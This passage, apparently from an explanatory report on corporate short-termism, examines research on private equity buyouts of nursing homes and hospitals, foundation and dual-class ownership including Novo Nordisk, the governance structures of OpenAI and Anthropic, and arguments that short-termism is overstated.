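The distance method would fail if funds had bought homes in areas where older people's health was about to get worse. Adjusting for local income and poverty hardly changed the result. The researchers also repeated the analysis with false, earlier buyout dates and found no sign of rising deaths. If the estimate applies to every patient in the funds' homes, the buyouts caused about 22,500 extra deaths over 12 years.

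According to the Better Care Playbook, the first draft, *Does Private Equity Investment in Healthcare Benefit Patients?* (2021), also found that patients were 50% more likely to receive antipsychotic drugs, which doctors generally avoid giving older people. The main text of the 2023 revision contains no result for drugs, so the figure is weak evidence. The estimated rise in billing fell from 19% in the draft to 8% in the revision, but the estimate for deaths barely changed.

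### Fewer aides and more registered nurses

Nursing homes employ registered nurses, who plan treatment, and less qualified staff, who do most of the washing, lifting and feeding. After a buyout, the less qualified staff spent about five minutes less per day with each patient, a 2.8% drop, while registered nurses spent about two and a half minutes more, a 10% rise.

Cuts to the hours of less qualified staff could explain why deaths rose proportionally more among lower-risk patients (14%) than among high-risk ones (8%). Patients with serious conditions need registered nurses most, while others may depend more on help with using the toilet or keeping clean. But Gupta and colleagues calculate from earlier research that the staffing cuts would raise the death rate by only about 0.25 percentage points, an eighth of the increase they found.

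Longer stays may also have contributed. Patients became 4 percentage points more likely to stay beyond 15 days, while the share staying 35 days or more changed little. Medicare pays the full cost for the first 20 days, so keeping a patient from day 12 to day 20 brings in more money, but it also exposes the patient to infections and falls for longer.

### Nursing homes with nearby rivals

Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta (2026), in *Private Equity, Consumers, and Competition*, reached a more favourable conclusion about staffing. They matched 1,001 homes that funds had bought with 4,461 similar for-profit homes that no fund had owned, and compared them for four years before and after each buyout. They measured competition using the other nursing homes within ten kilometres of where potential patients lived.

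On average, total spending on nursing staff hardly changed after a buyout. It rose by $2.08 per patient per day, or 3.4%, where competition was strong, enough for a typical home to hire one more full-time registered nurse, but didn't change where competition was weak. Funds usually buy whole chains, so Gandhi and colleagues could also compare homes in the same deal. They found the same pattern, which makes it less likely that funds had simply picked improving homes in competitive areas. But the two estimates are imprecise, and their margins of error overlap.

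The effect of buyouts also changed over time. Before 2007, homes with little competition cut staff spending by $3.40 per patient per day after a buyout, or 5.5%. From 2009, homes with strong competition raised it by $2.96, or 4.8%. An earlier draft, summarised in the UCLA Anderson Review, reported a 4.3% cut in less competitive markets, but the published version's overall estimate for the least competitive markets is close to zero.

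A nursing home can spend the same amount on staff while giving patients fewer minutes of care. Gandhi and colleagues value a registered nurse's time at $37.24 an hour and a nursing assistant's at $14.77. If a home replaces ten minutes of an assistant's time with four minutes of a registered nurse's, it still spends about $2.50, but the patient gets six fewer minutes of care. This helps reconcile the two studies, because both found a shift from less qualified staff to registered nurses. Whether the shift helps patients depends on what they need.

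The results for deaths fit the competition theory less well. Gupta and colleagues found a larger increase in cities than in rural counties, although homes in cities usually have more rivals nearby. A study of Ohio nursing homes by Huang and Bowblis (2019) also used distance and found little evidence that care got worse, but it covered long-stay residents of only five chains and didn't examine deaths.

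### Star ratings and self-reported staffing

Part of the change after 2008 probably came from a new rating system. In December 2008, the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) began giving every nursing home between one and five stars. The overall score combined ratings for staffing, health inspections and other quality measures, such as pressure ulcers. CMS had published much of this information before, but few patients seem to have used it. After the ratings began, one-star homes typically lost 8% of their market share and five-star homes gained over 6%, according to research that Gandhi and colleagues cite.

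The staffing rating combined one score for registered nurses with another for all nursing staff, so a registered nurse's hours counted towards both. Licensed practical nurses, the middle grade, counted no more than nursing assistants but cost about 60% more. A manager who wanted more stars for the same money would therefore hire registered nurses and cut practical nurses. Homes owned by private equity funds did this much more than other homes, raising spending on registered nurses by an extra 17.2% of the average and cutting spending on practical nurses by 5.2%.

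The funds' homes gained 0.14 stars in their rating for registered nurses relative to other homes, while their rating for total staffing fell by 0.21. CMS displayed the registered nurse rating on its website but not the total staffing rating. The homes improved what patients could see, as the theory of measured and unmeasured tasks predicts. This may still have helped some patients, since registered nurses matter for clinical care.

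Homes could also raise their ratings without improving care. They reported their own staffing for the weeks just before an inspection, and their own staff filled in the patient assessments used for some of the quality measures. False reports were illegal, but inspections were unannounced and came about once a year, so a home could guess when to expect one and legally bring in extra staff temporarily.

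CMS began requiring homes to submit daily staffing figures from payroll records in 2016 and started using them in its ratings in April 2018. That July, Kaiser Health News reported that the new method showed lower staffing than the old one at seven in ten homes. Some of the difference may have come from stricter rules on which hours counted. But Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski (2019) found in the payroll records that staffing rose around inspections and fell afterwards, and that it was much lower at weekends. The old system had therefore measured homes when their staffing was unusually high.

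This weakens the staffing evidence in both studies, whose data end in 2017. Gandhi and colleagues assume that any extra exaggeration by private equity owners didn't vary with competition. But ratings are more useful to patients with more homes to choose from, so homes with many rivals had the most to gain from exaggerating. Gupta and colleagues' result for deaths doesn't have this problem because it comes from Medicare's own records.

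### Falls and infections in hospitals

Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023) compared 51 hospitals that private equity funds had bought with 259 similar hospitals. They used Medicare claims for about 4.8 million stays between 2009 and 2019 to count harms that patients suffered during treatment. These harms rose by 25.4% after a buyout relative to the comparison hospitals, mainly because of falls and bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes that doctors place in large veins.

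The increase is small in absolute terms. According to NIHCM (2024), a health research foundation, harms occurred in just over 10,000 of the stays, or about 21 per 10,000. A 25.4% rise from that rate would be about five extra cases per 10,000 stays.

Medical Xpress (2023) reported that surgical wound infections doubled at the acquired hospitals, from 10.8 to 21.6 per 10,000, while they fell at the others. The increase of 10.8 per 10,000 is larger than the estimated rise in all harms combined, so this rate probably applies only to surgical patients.

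Song told The Hospitalist that a hospital's mix of patients and the way it records their treatment affect these harms less than they affect other measures. A hospital can't easily blame a patient's fall on an existing illness. But the researchers identified the harms from billing codes, so a hospital that recorded falls more carefully after a buyout would look worse even if no more patients had fallen.

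In-hospital deaths fell slightly at the acquired hospitals relative to the others, but death rates 30 days after discharge did not differ. Kannan and colleagues attribute the decrease to transfers, according to Medical Economics. If a hospital transfers a dying patient, the death is not included in its in-hospital deaths.

### Deaths in emergency departments

In 2025, Kannan and colleagues compared 49 hospitals acquired by private equity firms with 293 matched hospitals. The study covered about 7.2 million emergency department visits and 880,000 intensive care stays (HealthDay, 2025). The acquired hospitals cut salary spending in emergency and intensive care by 16 to 18%, while the matched hospitals increased theirs.

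Deaths in the emergency department rose by 13% relative to the matched hospitals, or seven extra deaths per 10,000 visits, according to the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP). This implies a rise from about 54 to 61 deaths per 10,000 visits. A hospital with 2,000 Medicare emergency visits a year would have about 12 deaths instead of 11. Neither patients nor a prospective buyer could detect this change at a single hospital, because chance alone could easily cause a difference of one death.

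Fierce Healthcare's *Staffing cuts, ED mortality increases follow private equity hospital acquisition, study finds* reports that the study found no significant difference in deaths in intensive care. However, acquired hospitals transferred more patients, particularly sicker ones, out of both intensive care and the emergency department, so some deaths may have occurred elsewhere. Those transfers should have lowered the number of deaths recorded in the emergency department, which makes the rise there more worrying. But if patients waited longer for a bed, some who would have died on a ward may have died in the emergency department instead. The link to staffing is plausible, though the cuts and the rise in deaths could also share a cause, such as new management.

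Gao, Kim and Sevilir (2025) reported more positive results in *Private equity in the hospital industry*. They found that acquired hospitals became more profitable and cut jobs, but the lasting cuts fell mainly on administrators, not on doctors and nurses. They found no clear increase in deaths or readmissions. If a hospital had too many administrators, buyers could make it more profitable without harming patients, as Jensen's theory suggests.

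The findings on patients partly agree, since Kannan and colleagues also found no increase in deaths 30 days after patients left hospital. A hospital can have more falls and infections without a detectable rise in overall deaths. The disagreement about staff is harder to explain. Gao and colleagues looked at jobs across the whole hospital, while the 2025 study found cuts in two departments where understaffing is especially dangerous.

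In an earlier study with Suhas Gondi (2020), Bruch and Song had found that acquired hospitals improved on some measures of whether staff followed recommended procedures. Managers can raise such scores by making sure staff complete and record each step, whereas preventing falls may require more people on the ward at night. But whether a measure is public can't explain all the results, because Medicare also publishes hospitals' infection rates.

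### Harm to patients and harm to owners

The cuts in care may have harmed patients without being short-termist, because the nursing homes that funds bought didn't lose customers. Gupta and colleagues observed these homes for an average of eight years after the buyout and found that admissions rose by 3.3%, apparently at the expense of other homes. An owner who planned to keep such a home forever might have made the same cuts.

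Gupta and colleagues also tested whether older funds, which have less time left to repay their investors, made deeper cuts, and found no clear difference. This result gives little support to the idea that an approaching deadline causes the harm, although private equity owners may all have such short horizons that a few years' difference hardly matters.

Debt may matter more, since ratings and staffing fell further at homes that already had larger debts and other liabilities before the buyout. After a buyout, interest payments more than tripled and rent for buildings rose by 77%, while the homes' reported profit didn't change. A home with these extra costs may cut staff to pay this month's bills, even if better care would earn more in the long run. ManorCare's bankruptcy suggests that owners can add more of these costs than homes can pay, but by then Carlyle had already received $6.1 billion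 for the property.

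## Whether other forms of ownership protect long-run investment

Private equity funds usually sell a company within seven years. If an approaching sale makes owners neglect the long run, companies should invest better under owners who rarely or cannot sell. Many private firms belong to the people who run them, and some of Denmark's largest companies belong to foundations that expect to keep them indefinitely. But an owner who never sells may also leave poor managers in charge for longer than stock market investors would.

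### Private firms and listed firms

*Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing*, by Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, compares American firms listed on the stock market with similar private firms, using more than 400,000 annual records of private firms from 2001 to 2011. The private firms invested substantially more, although listed firms can raise money more cheaply. The private firms' investment also responded about four times as strongly to new opportunities.

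The best evidence for short-termism in the study by Asker and colleagues comes from comparing industries by how strongly share prices reacted to earnings news. Where prices didn't react, listed and private firms responded equally to investment opportunities. The more prices reacted, the less listed firms responded, while private firms' response didn't change. This pattern wouldn't appear if listed firms responded weakly because their managers preferred a quiet life, rather than because they feared for the share price.

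Their explanation also extends the problem beyond the hidden investments in Stein's model. Even when investors see exactly how much a firm invests, they may not know how much it should invest. A manager can then cut investment openly and hope investors mistake the higher profit for a stronger business.

Other researchers have found the opposite. Erik Gilje and Jérôme Taillard (2016) examined 74,670 drilling projects in the American natural gas industry, where they could observe investment opportunities more directly. Private firms responded less to new opportunities than listed firms did, and when an opportunity needed a lot of capital, they tended to sell it to a listed firm instead of drilling. Naomi Feldman and colleagues (2021) used corporate tax returns and found that listed firms invested more than private ones, especially in research.

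The studies disagree partly because they count different kinds of investment. Asker and colleagues measured investment in fixed assets, which leaves out research. Industries also differ in how much outside money they need. A private restaurant chain can open branches out of its profits, but a gas producer may need hundreds of millions of dollars before it sells anything. Because a listing brings in money but adds pressure for short-term results, it could easily increase investment in one industry and reduce it in another.

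### What happens to inventors after a listing

Comparing a firm before and after it lists its shares is misleading, because firms often list just after a breakthrough, and their next inventions would probably be less important even if they had stayed private. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, therefore compared firms that completed an initial public offering (IPO), their first sale of shares to the public, with firms that applied for one and then withdrew.

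Firms that withdrew their share offerings might still be worse than those that went public. To deal with this, Bernstein used changes in the Nasdaq, an American stock index with many technology companies, during the weeks when a firm was looking for buyers for its shares. A fall in the index makes a firm more likely to withdraw, whatever the quality of its research.

The index is used here in the same way as patients' distance from a nursing home in Gupta and colleagues' study. Suppose 90 of 100 firms complete their offerings when the index rises but only 70 of 100 do when it falls, and that patents later receive an average of 6.4 citations in the first group and 7.2 in the second. If the market affected patents only through the decision to list, listing reduced citations by an average of 4 per patent (0.8 ÷ 0.2). If patents at firms that stayed private receive 10 citations, that is a 40%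 fall.

According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2013), citations per patent fell by about 40% in the five years after a firm listed, while firms that withdrew their planned listings and stayed private continued as before. Almost a third of the withdrawals between 1985 and 2003 came in 2000, when the dot-com bubble burst. This weakens the comparison, because the crash may have changed technology firms' prospects regardless of whether they listed.

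The decline could have causes other than pressure for quick profits. Many skilled inventors left after the listing, and those who stayed became less productive. An inventor who can suddenly sell valuable shares has a good reason to leave, even if the firm still invests for the long run. Listed firms also hired new inventors and bought innovations from outside, so the fall in the quality of their own patents overstates any loss of innovation. However, Bernstein found a smaller decline at firms whose chief executive also chaired the board. Such executives are harder to dismiss, which suggests that fear of dismissal explains part of the decline.

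### How an industrial foundation owns a company

An industrial foundation has no owners of its own. Thomsen and Kavadis (2022) describe such foundations as independent, self-governing bodies that own companies. Typically, a founder gives the foundation a controlling stake in a company and writes a charter that the foundation's board must follow. The board usually chooses its own new members, and in Denmark a public authority supervises it. PhiLab's *Danish Industrial Foundations* gives Novo Nordisk, Carlsberg and Maersk as examples of foundation-controlled companies.

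A foundation can keep control of a company while other investors supply most of the money. Suppose a company has 24 A shares with ten votes each and 76 B shares with one vote each, or 316 votes in all. A foundation that owns all the A shares and four B shares has 28% of the capital but 244 votes, or 77%. These are roughly the proportions at the drug maker Novo Nordisk. A raider who bought all the remaining shares would still be outvoted, and couldn't buy the foundation because nobody owns it.

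The company pays dividends to the foundation as it does to other shareholders. The foundation can keep this money in reserve, invest it in the company or other businesses, or give it away, often for scientific research. Its board members can't take the profits for themselves.

*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) used Danish data to compare foundation-owned companies with others. The foundation-owned companies changed owners much less often, borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour. Steen Thomsen and Caspar Rose (2004) studied companies listed in Copenhagen and found that foundation-owned ones performed at least as well financially as the rest. This is evidence against the view that a company without profit-seeking owners will waste its money.

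These results don't show that other companies would do better under a foundation. A founder with a failing business has little to give away, so foundations tend to receive companies that are already successful. If 4% of firms failed every year, only about 20% would last 40 years. A firm transferred to a foundation in its fortieth year would already have survived that long, so comparing total lifetimes would wrongly attribute those years to foundation ownership. A better test would follow similar firms from the year of the transfer. Even that test wouldn't account for some differences, such as a founder who cared more about the firm's future than about selling it.

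Long survival is also weak evidence of good investment. In Dutta and Radner's model, the firms that last longest pay their owners too little and build up reserves, which makes the firms less valuable. Low debt would also help firms survive longer. The lower turnover of managers is just as hard to interpret, since patient and inattentive owners would both dismiss fewer managers.

Industrial foundations helped pay for this research. Thomsen and colleagues' *Corrigendum* (2019) lists nine among the funders, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation. The findings may still be right, but independent confirmation would be valuable.

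### Novo Nordisk's lost lead

Novo Nordisk shows how patient a foundation can be. It began working on drugs based on the hormone GLP-1 in the early 1990s and didn't launch Wegovy, its most successful weight-loss drug, until 2021. Few managers who cared mainly about this year's profit would have kept going. But Novo Nordisk's American rival Eli Lilly, which no foundation controls, developed an even more effective drug, so research on this timescale doesn't require a foundation.

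In mid-2024 Novo Nordisk was the most valuable company in Europe. Over the next year it lost much of its lead in the United States to Eli Lilly and to pharmacies selling cheaper copies of its drugs, and its share price fell by more than half. In May 2025 it announced that its chief executive, Lars Fruergaard Jørgensen, would leave, and said the falling share price was one reason. His successor announced about 9,000 job cuts that September. In October the chair and six other directors said they would leave because they couldn't agree with the foundation that controls the company about how much of the board to replace. The foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, took over as chair of the company.

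The foundation replaced the chief executive less than a year after the share price peaked, and then replaced most of the directors whom shareholders elect, so a foundation can hold managers to account. It also reacted to the share price, which an owner that doesn't intend to sell can in theory ignore. But the price reflected a real loss of customers, so the reaction wasn't necessarily impatient.

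The weakness is that other investors can't overrule the foundation. Sørensen criticised the old board for being slow to recognise changes in the American market, but the foundation had controlled the votes throughout. Other investors held about 72% of the capital but only about 23% of the votes, so they could neither have replaced the board sooner nor stopped the foundation from replacing it. Sørensen had himself been chief executive until the end of 2016. If his judgement turns out to be poor, only the foundation's own board can easily remove him.

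### Investors who investigate and investors who sell

Most listed companies have no controlling owner. Their largest shareholders are usually institutions, such as pension funds and mutual funds, and these differ greatly in how long they keep their shares.

Brian Bushee (1998) studied American firms that could avoid an impending fall in profits by cutting research spending. Managers were less likely to make the cut when institutions owned more of the firm, but more likely to when much of it belonged to institutions that traded often and bought shares in firms whose profits had been rising. Asker and colleagues similarly found that listed firms responded least to investment opportunities when short-term institutions owned a lot of their shares. Neither result proves that the investors caused the behaviour, because investors who trade often may prefer firms that already concentrate on quarterly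 profit.

Philippe Aghion, John Van Reenen and Luigi Zingales (2013) explained how institutional investors might encourage innovation by investigating why a company's results are poor. Suppose 80 of 100 chief executives are able and 20 are weak. Three-quarters of the weak ones have three bad years, and so do a quarter of the able ones, through bad luck. An owner who dismisses everyone with poor results removes 15 weak managers but also 20 able ones. Able managers who expect this will avoid risky research. An owner who never dismisses anyone keeps all 20 weak managers. An owner who investigates, and judges correctly four times out of five, removes 12 weak managers and only four able ones.

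Aghion and colleagues found that American firms with more institutional ownership produced more heavily cited patents for a given amount of research, and were less likely to dismiss their chief executive after profits fell. The link with innovation was stronger where firms faced more competition. These results fit the idea that informed owners protect able managers from the consequences of bad luck. If institutions mainly worked by forcing lazy managers to try harder, the link should be weaker where competition is strong, because competition would already put pressure on those managers.

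Investors with short horizons can be useful too. Mariassunta Giannetti and Xiaoyun Yu (2021) studied firms that suddenly faced much stronger competition, for example after tariff cuts. Firms with more short-term institutional investors had smaller declines in sales and employment and performed better in the long run. These firms also introduced more new products and replaced more executives. When a firm's plan has stopped working, an investor who threatens to sell may make its managers abandon it sooner.

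Managers who face little pressure may avoid difficult decisions. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2003) studied American state laws that made takeovers harder. Protected firms paid higher wages, closed fewer old factories and opened fewer new ones, and their productivity fell. If fear of a takeover had been holding back investment in new factories, protection should have encouraged it. Later researchers have questioned whether these laws added much to the defences that firms already had, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

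### Shares with extra votes

Founders can get much of a foundation's protection by keeping shares with extra votes and selling ordinary shares to the public. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta this way. Unlike a foundation's board, a founder can usually sell control or pass it to heirs, and may become rich enough not to care much about the company's results.

Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that companies with dual-class shares tended to be worth more than comparable companies when they first listed, but lost this advantage as they aged. A founder's judgement may be valuable while the business is new and investors understand it poorly, but twenty years later the founder's extra votes may protect a founder who has fallen behind. Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie (2009) found that the further insiders' votes exceeded their share of the capital, the more their companies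 paid the chief executive and the worse their acquisitions were for shareholders.

These studies support giving founders extra votes for a limited time. They can't show exactly how long those votes should last, because the founders who ask for them may be the ones who expect to need protection.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began as a non-profit. In October 2025 it reorganised its business as a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Built to benefit everyone*, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation held about 26% of the company, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. OpenAI has sold more shares since, so these percentages have probably changed.

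OpenAI's foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them at any time, and the directors choose the chief executive. Like a Danish foundation, OpenAI's foundation has no owners and gains if the company becomes more valuable. But when OpenAI adopted this structure, nearly all the foundation's directors, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board, so the power to remove the company's directors lay largely with those same directors.

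A board with the legal power to dismiss a chief executive may still be unable to make the dismissal last. In November 2023, OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Sam Altman, and nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. Within five days he was back and most of the board had gone. Many employees had been expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion, which gave them a financial reason to want him back, though many may simply have trusted him more than the board.

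OpenAI's shares are not yet listed. Nairametrics' *Anthropic files for IPO, plans Nasdaq listing under ticker ANT* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its IPO plans and was seeking $30 billion from private investors in September, at a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is also a public benefit corporation, but it divides control between a trust and its founders. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the authorised directors. The seven founders together have 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Public investors get one vote a share. In *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares the arrangement with that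 of the New York Times Company, where a family elects most of the directors through a separate class of shares.

The trust has five members with no financial interest in the company. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. They can't directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to elect directors willing to do it.

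The right to fill most board seats doesn't always produce a majority of the directors in office. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) notes that on 7 October the trust could elect four of seven directors but had left one seat empty since May. Its three directors were therefore only half of the six in office, and the chief executive could break a tie.

A large enough supermajority of stockholders can also change the trust's powers without its consent, under "failsafe" provisions mentioned in Anthropic's description of the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together have enough votes to do so. If he is right, the trust is an effective check on outside investors but a much weaker one on the founders.

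The extra votes held by Anthropic's founders will end when enough of them have left, not on a fixed date. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, a 450-day transition starts once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row. The company then cancels the special shares. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will after that serve staggered three-year terms, so a hostile investor couldn't replace the whole board at once. If founders' judgement gets worse with age, as the research on dual-class shares suggests it might, the lack of a fixed end date could protect them for too long.

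Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold them at $83 each and they closed the first day at $97.17, valuing the company at about $1.75 trillion, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes Amodei's promise that day not to "bend to either business or political pressure".

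### How closely they resemble Danish foundations

| | Danish industrial foundation | OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic's trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses its members | Usually its own board | Its own board | The trustees |
| Directors it can elect | Usually most | All | A majority |
| Stake in the company's profits | Large | About 26% in October 2025 | None |
| Can a raider buy control from it? | No | No | No |

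OpenAI's arrangement is closer to the Danish model because its foundation has a large stake in the company, so a bad investment costs the foundation money it could have given away. Anthropic's trustees lose nothing if the company becomes less valuable. This makes it easier for them to put the public first but gives them less reason to notice ordinary bad management. Anthropic defends the design by pointing to externalities, the effects of AI on people who neither own the company nor buy from it. If the trust's directors delayed a profitable product because it was dangerous to the public, the delay might be right even if it reduced the company's long-run value. The Danish studies measure how companies perform and survive, so they can't show whether a trust would make such decisions well.

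The two AI companies also depend much more on outside money than the cautious companies with little debt in the Danish studies. Nairametrics reports that Anthropic expects to spend at least $265.6 billion on computing in the coming years, and Mowshowitz puts its commitments at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand before the listing. In Stein's model, a firm that will soon need to sell shares has a reason to care about today's price, even if its managers' jobs are secure. At its first closing price, Anthropic could raise another $50 billion by selling about 515 million shares, but it would have to sell more than a billion if the price halved.

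## The case that short-termism is overstated

Amazon had no profit when it went public, but investors valued it at about half a billion dollars, according to the legal magazine Business Law Today. Sceptics see such companies as a sign that investors can look well beyond the next quarter. They also argue that if American firms had been giving up good investments for decades, the damage would by now be visible in profits, research spending and share prices across the economy.

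### Decades of warnings

Around 1980, critics warned that impatient managers would ruin American industry. *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (Kaplan, 2018) asks why the predicted decline in profits and share prices never came. More than 35 years later, profits were high and so were share prices relative to profits, which suggests that investors still expected firms to grow. Kaplan also looked at venture capital funds, which finance young companies. If listed firms were turning down good long-term projects, these funds should have earned exceptional returns by taking them on, but they did not consistently earn such returns.

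This argument counts against the claim that short-termism is ruining the economy, but a smaller loss could easily go unnoticed. Suppose firms earn $100 billion in total, and every year they cut $2 billion of research that would have earned $0.3 billion a year from then on. For the first seven years, profits are higher than they would have been. After 35 years, the past cuts cost $10.5 billion a year and the latest cut saves $2 billion, so profits are $8.5 billion lower. But if profits would otherwise have grown by 3% a year, they still reach about $273 billion instead of $281 billion, so firms look very successful. Terry's estimate of lost growth, 0.05 percentage points a year, would lower output by less than 2% over the same period.

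High share prices are also ambiguous evidence, because they can reflect either expected growth or a lower required return. A share that pays $5 a year forever is worth $50 to investors who want a 10% return. Its value rises to about $71 if they expect the payment to grow by 3% a year, or if they expect no growth but will accept a 7% return. Interest rates fell a long way between the early 1980s and 2018, so high prices may partly reflect cheaper capital. Gormsen and Huber's research suggests that firms were slow to lower their hurdle rates in response. If so, share prices could be high even while firms rejected many projects.

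Sampson and Shi (2018), in *Are US firms and markets becoming more short-term oriented?*, reached the opposite conclusion from Kaplan. They estimate that investors discounted American listed firms more and more heavily between 1980 and 2013, and they find the same trend when they follow the same firms over time. Such estimates are hard to interpret because a share price that is low relative to forecast profits could mean that investors are impatient or that they don't believe the forecast.

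### Buybacks and new shares

Many critics blame share buybacks for leaving companies too little money to invest. Between 2007 and 2016, companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, spent $4.2 trillion on buybacks and $2.8 trillion on dividends, which together equaled 96% of their profits. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited such figures to support a bill to change how large companies are run.

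Fried and Wang (2018), in *Short-Termism and Capital Flows*, object that these figures count only the money that shareholders receive from companies, not the money they put back in by buying new shares. Consider a company with a profit of $100 million whose payments are in roughly the same proportions as those of the S&P 500:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Dividends and buybacks | $96 million |
| Minus new shares sold to investors for cash | $15 million |
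| Minus new shares given to staff as pay | $22 million |
| Minus new shares used to buy another company | $9 million |
| Net payment to shareholders | $50 million |

Shares given to staff count because staff usually sell them to investors. The company could have sold the shares itself and paid staff in cash, with the same result for everyone.

Profit is also a poor measure of what a company can invest, because the company has already deducted its research spending. If the company in the example spent $28 million on research, and lower taxes covered a quarter of that, it had $121 million to divide between shareholders and investment. Its net payment to shareholders was about 41% of this.

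Fried and Wang found that public companies outside the S&P 500 took in about $407 billion more from shareholders than they paid out. Across all public companies, net payments to shareholders were 41% of profit, or 33% when research spending is added back to profit. Kaplan also accounts for new borrowing and puts the figure at about 20%. Meanwhile, research spending reached a record share of revenue, and companies' cash holdings grew from $3.3 trillion to $4.9 trillion. In slides published by ECGI, a research network on corporate governance, Fried makes similar corrections to a report on listed European companies.

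The Roosevelt Institute's *Corporate Stocks* stresses that companies pay out more to shareholders than they raise from new shares. Fried and Wang also find net payments to shareholders of $3.3 trillion over the decade, but they disagree with the paper about how much this matters.

The correction shows who received the money better than it shows how much was left to invest. Suppose the shares given to staff in the example were worth only $12 million when the company promised them. The company saved about $12 million in wages but would have to spend $22 million to buy back the same number of shares. The extra $10 million went to staff instead of shareholders, but the company can't invest it either way.

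The growth in cash is good evidence that payouts did not leave public companies as a whole short of money. Fried and Wang infer that the companies had more money than good projects. But cash also grows when a manager cancels research to meet an earnings forecast, so the growth doesn't rule out that kind of short-termism. Fried and Wang accept that they can't observe what companies would have invested if payouts had been lower, and that some companies may have paid out too much.

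### Research at home and factories abroad

In his book *Missing the Target*, Harvard law professor Mark Roe makes the most detailed case that short-termism is overstated. In the second chapter, *Looking for the Economy-Wide Impact* (Roe, 2022), he points out that corporate research has been growing faster than the economy. In an extract published by Business Law Today, he argues that the clearer weakness in American research is a steep fall in government funding, which no change to the stock market would reverse.

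Spending on buildings and equipment has declined, as critics say, but Roe attributes this to changes in technology. He found that such spending fell more sharply in the rest of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, than in the United States, according to Columbia University's *Mark Roe on Leo Strine and the Big Picture*. If the stock market were the main cause, the fall should have been largest in the United States, where the stock market has the most influence over companies.

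Tom Vos's review of the book, *Why Stock Market Short-Termism Is Not the Problem in the US* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2022), gives reasons to expect less stock market pressure in continental Europe. More companies there have a controlling shareholder, executives receive less of their pay in shares, and activist investors, who buy a stake to demand changes, are rarer. These differences strengthen Roe's comparison, but the comparison can't rule out that stock market pressure reduced American investment, because weak economic growth could have reduced European investment by more.

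Roe also thinks that people blame short-termism for losses that have other causes. After the Wausau Paper Company closed a mill in Wisconsin, senators from both parties proposed a law to restrict the hedge funds that had pressed the company to change. But Americans were using less paper because they were sending emails and reading online. In Roe's view, the mill closed suddenly because the company had been too patient with an outdated plan.

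### Investors who pay for losses

Seven of the companies in the ten largest biotechnology initial public offerings of 2019 had no approved drug, yet they raised more than $1.95 billion. Spotify and Dropbox were losing money when they listed in 2018. Stein's reply about Genentech applies to these companies too. Investors pay little attention to a young company's current earnings, so these examples are weak evidence of how much pressure older companies face.

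Roe's example from the COVID-19 pandemic includes established companies. By early June 2020, analysts expected second-quarter profits to be more than 40% lower than a year earlier, but share prices soon recovered and ended the year at a record high. Patient investors should respond in roughly this way to a temporary fall in profits. If a share pays $5 a year forever and investors want a 10% return, losing 40% of next year's payment lowers the share's value by only $1.82, or less than 4%.

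However, everyone knew why profits had fallen in 2020, and many expected the cause to be temporary. By contrast, when one company misses its forecast by a few cents, investors may not be able to tell whether the cause is a research project or a failing business. Low interest rates also supported share prices that year, as Roe notes.

Spending on AI is now a much larger example. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* reports that the four companies planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment that year, 77% more than the year before. Much of it is for data centres. This spending disproves any claim that the stock market makes every large company avoid investments that are slow to pay off.

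Spending on data centres doesn't show that the projects are worth more in the long run than they cost. In Stein's model, managers sacrifice the investments that investors can't see, but investors can see a data centre. Accounting rules also favour data centres, because companies deduct their cost from profit gradually. A company could therefore build data centres while cutting staff training to reach its forecast.

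Short-term pressure can even cause too much investment. Lucian Bebchuk and Lars Stole showed in 1993 that this can happen when investors see how much a company invests but not how productive the investment is. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre that will bring in only $8 billion in present value. If investors assume that only companies with excellent products build such data centres, they may value this one at $12 billion. The company's market value then rises by $2 billion, although the company has lost $2 billion. A manager who plans to sell shares soon would gain from building the data centre.

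At two of the four companies, Meta and Alphabet (Google's parent), the founders can also outvote other shareholders. Their willingness to spend is therefore weak evidence about managers whom shareholders can more easily replace.

### McKinsey's long-term companies

Evidence on the other side can be just as hard to interpret. In 2017 the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of a consulting firm, sorted 615 American companies using five indicators:

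| Indicator | What counts as long-term |
|---|---|
| Investment | High capital spending relative to depreciation |
| Earnings quality | Profits that reflect cash received more than accounting estimates |
| Margin growth | Profits that don't grow much faster than revenue |
| Quarterly management | Not beating forecasts by under two cents a share more often than missing by under two cents |
| Earnings per share | Growth that comes from higher profits, not from having fewer shares |

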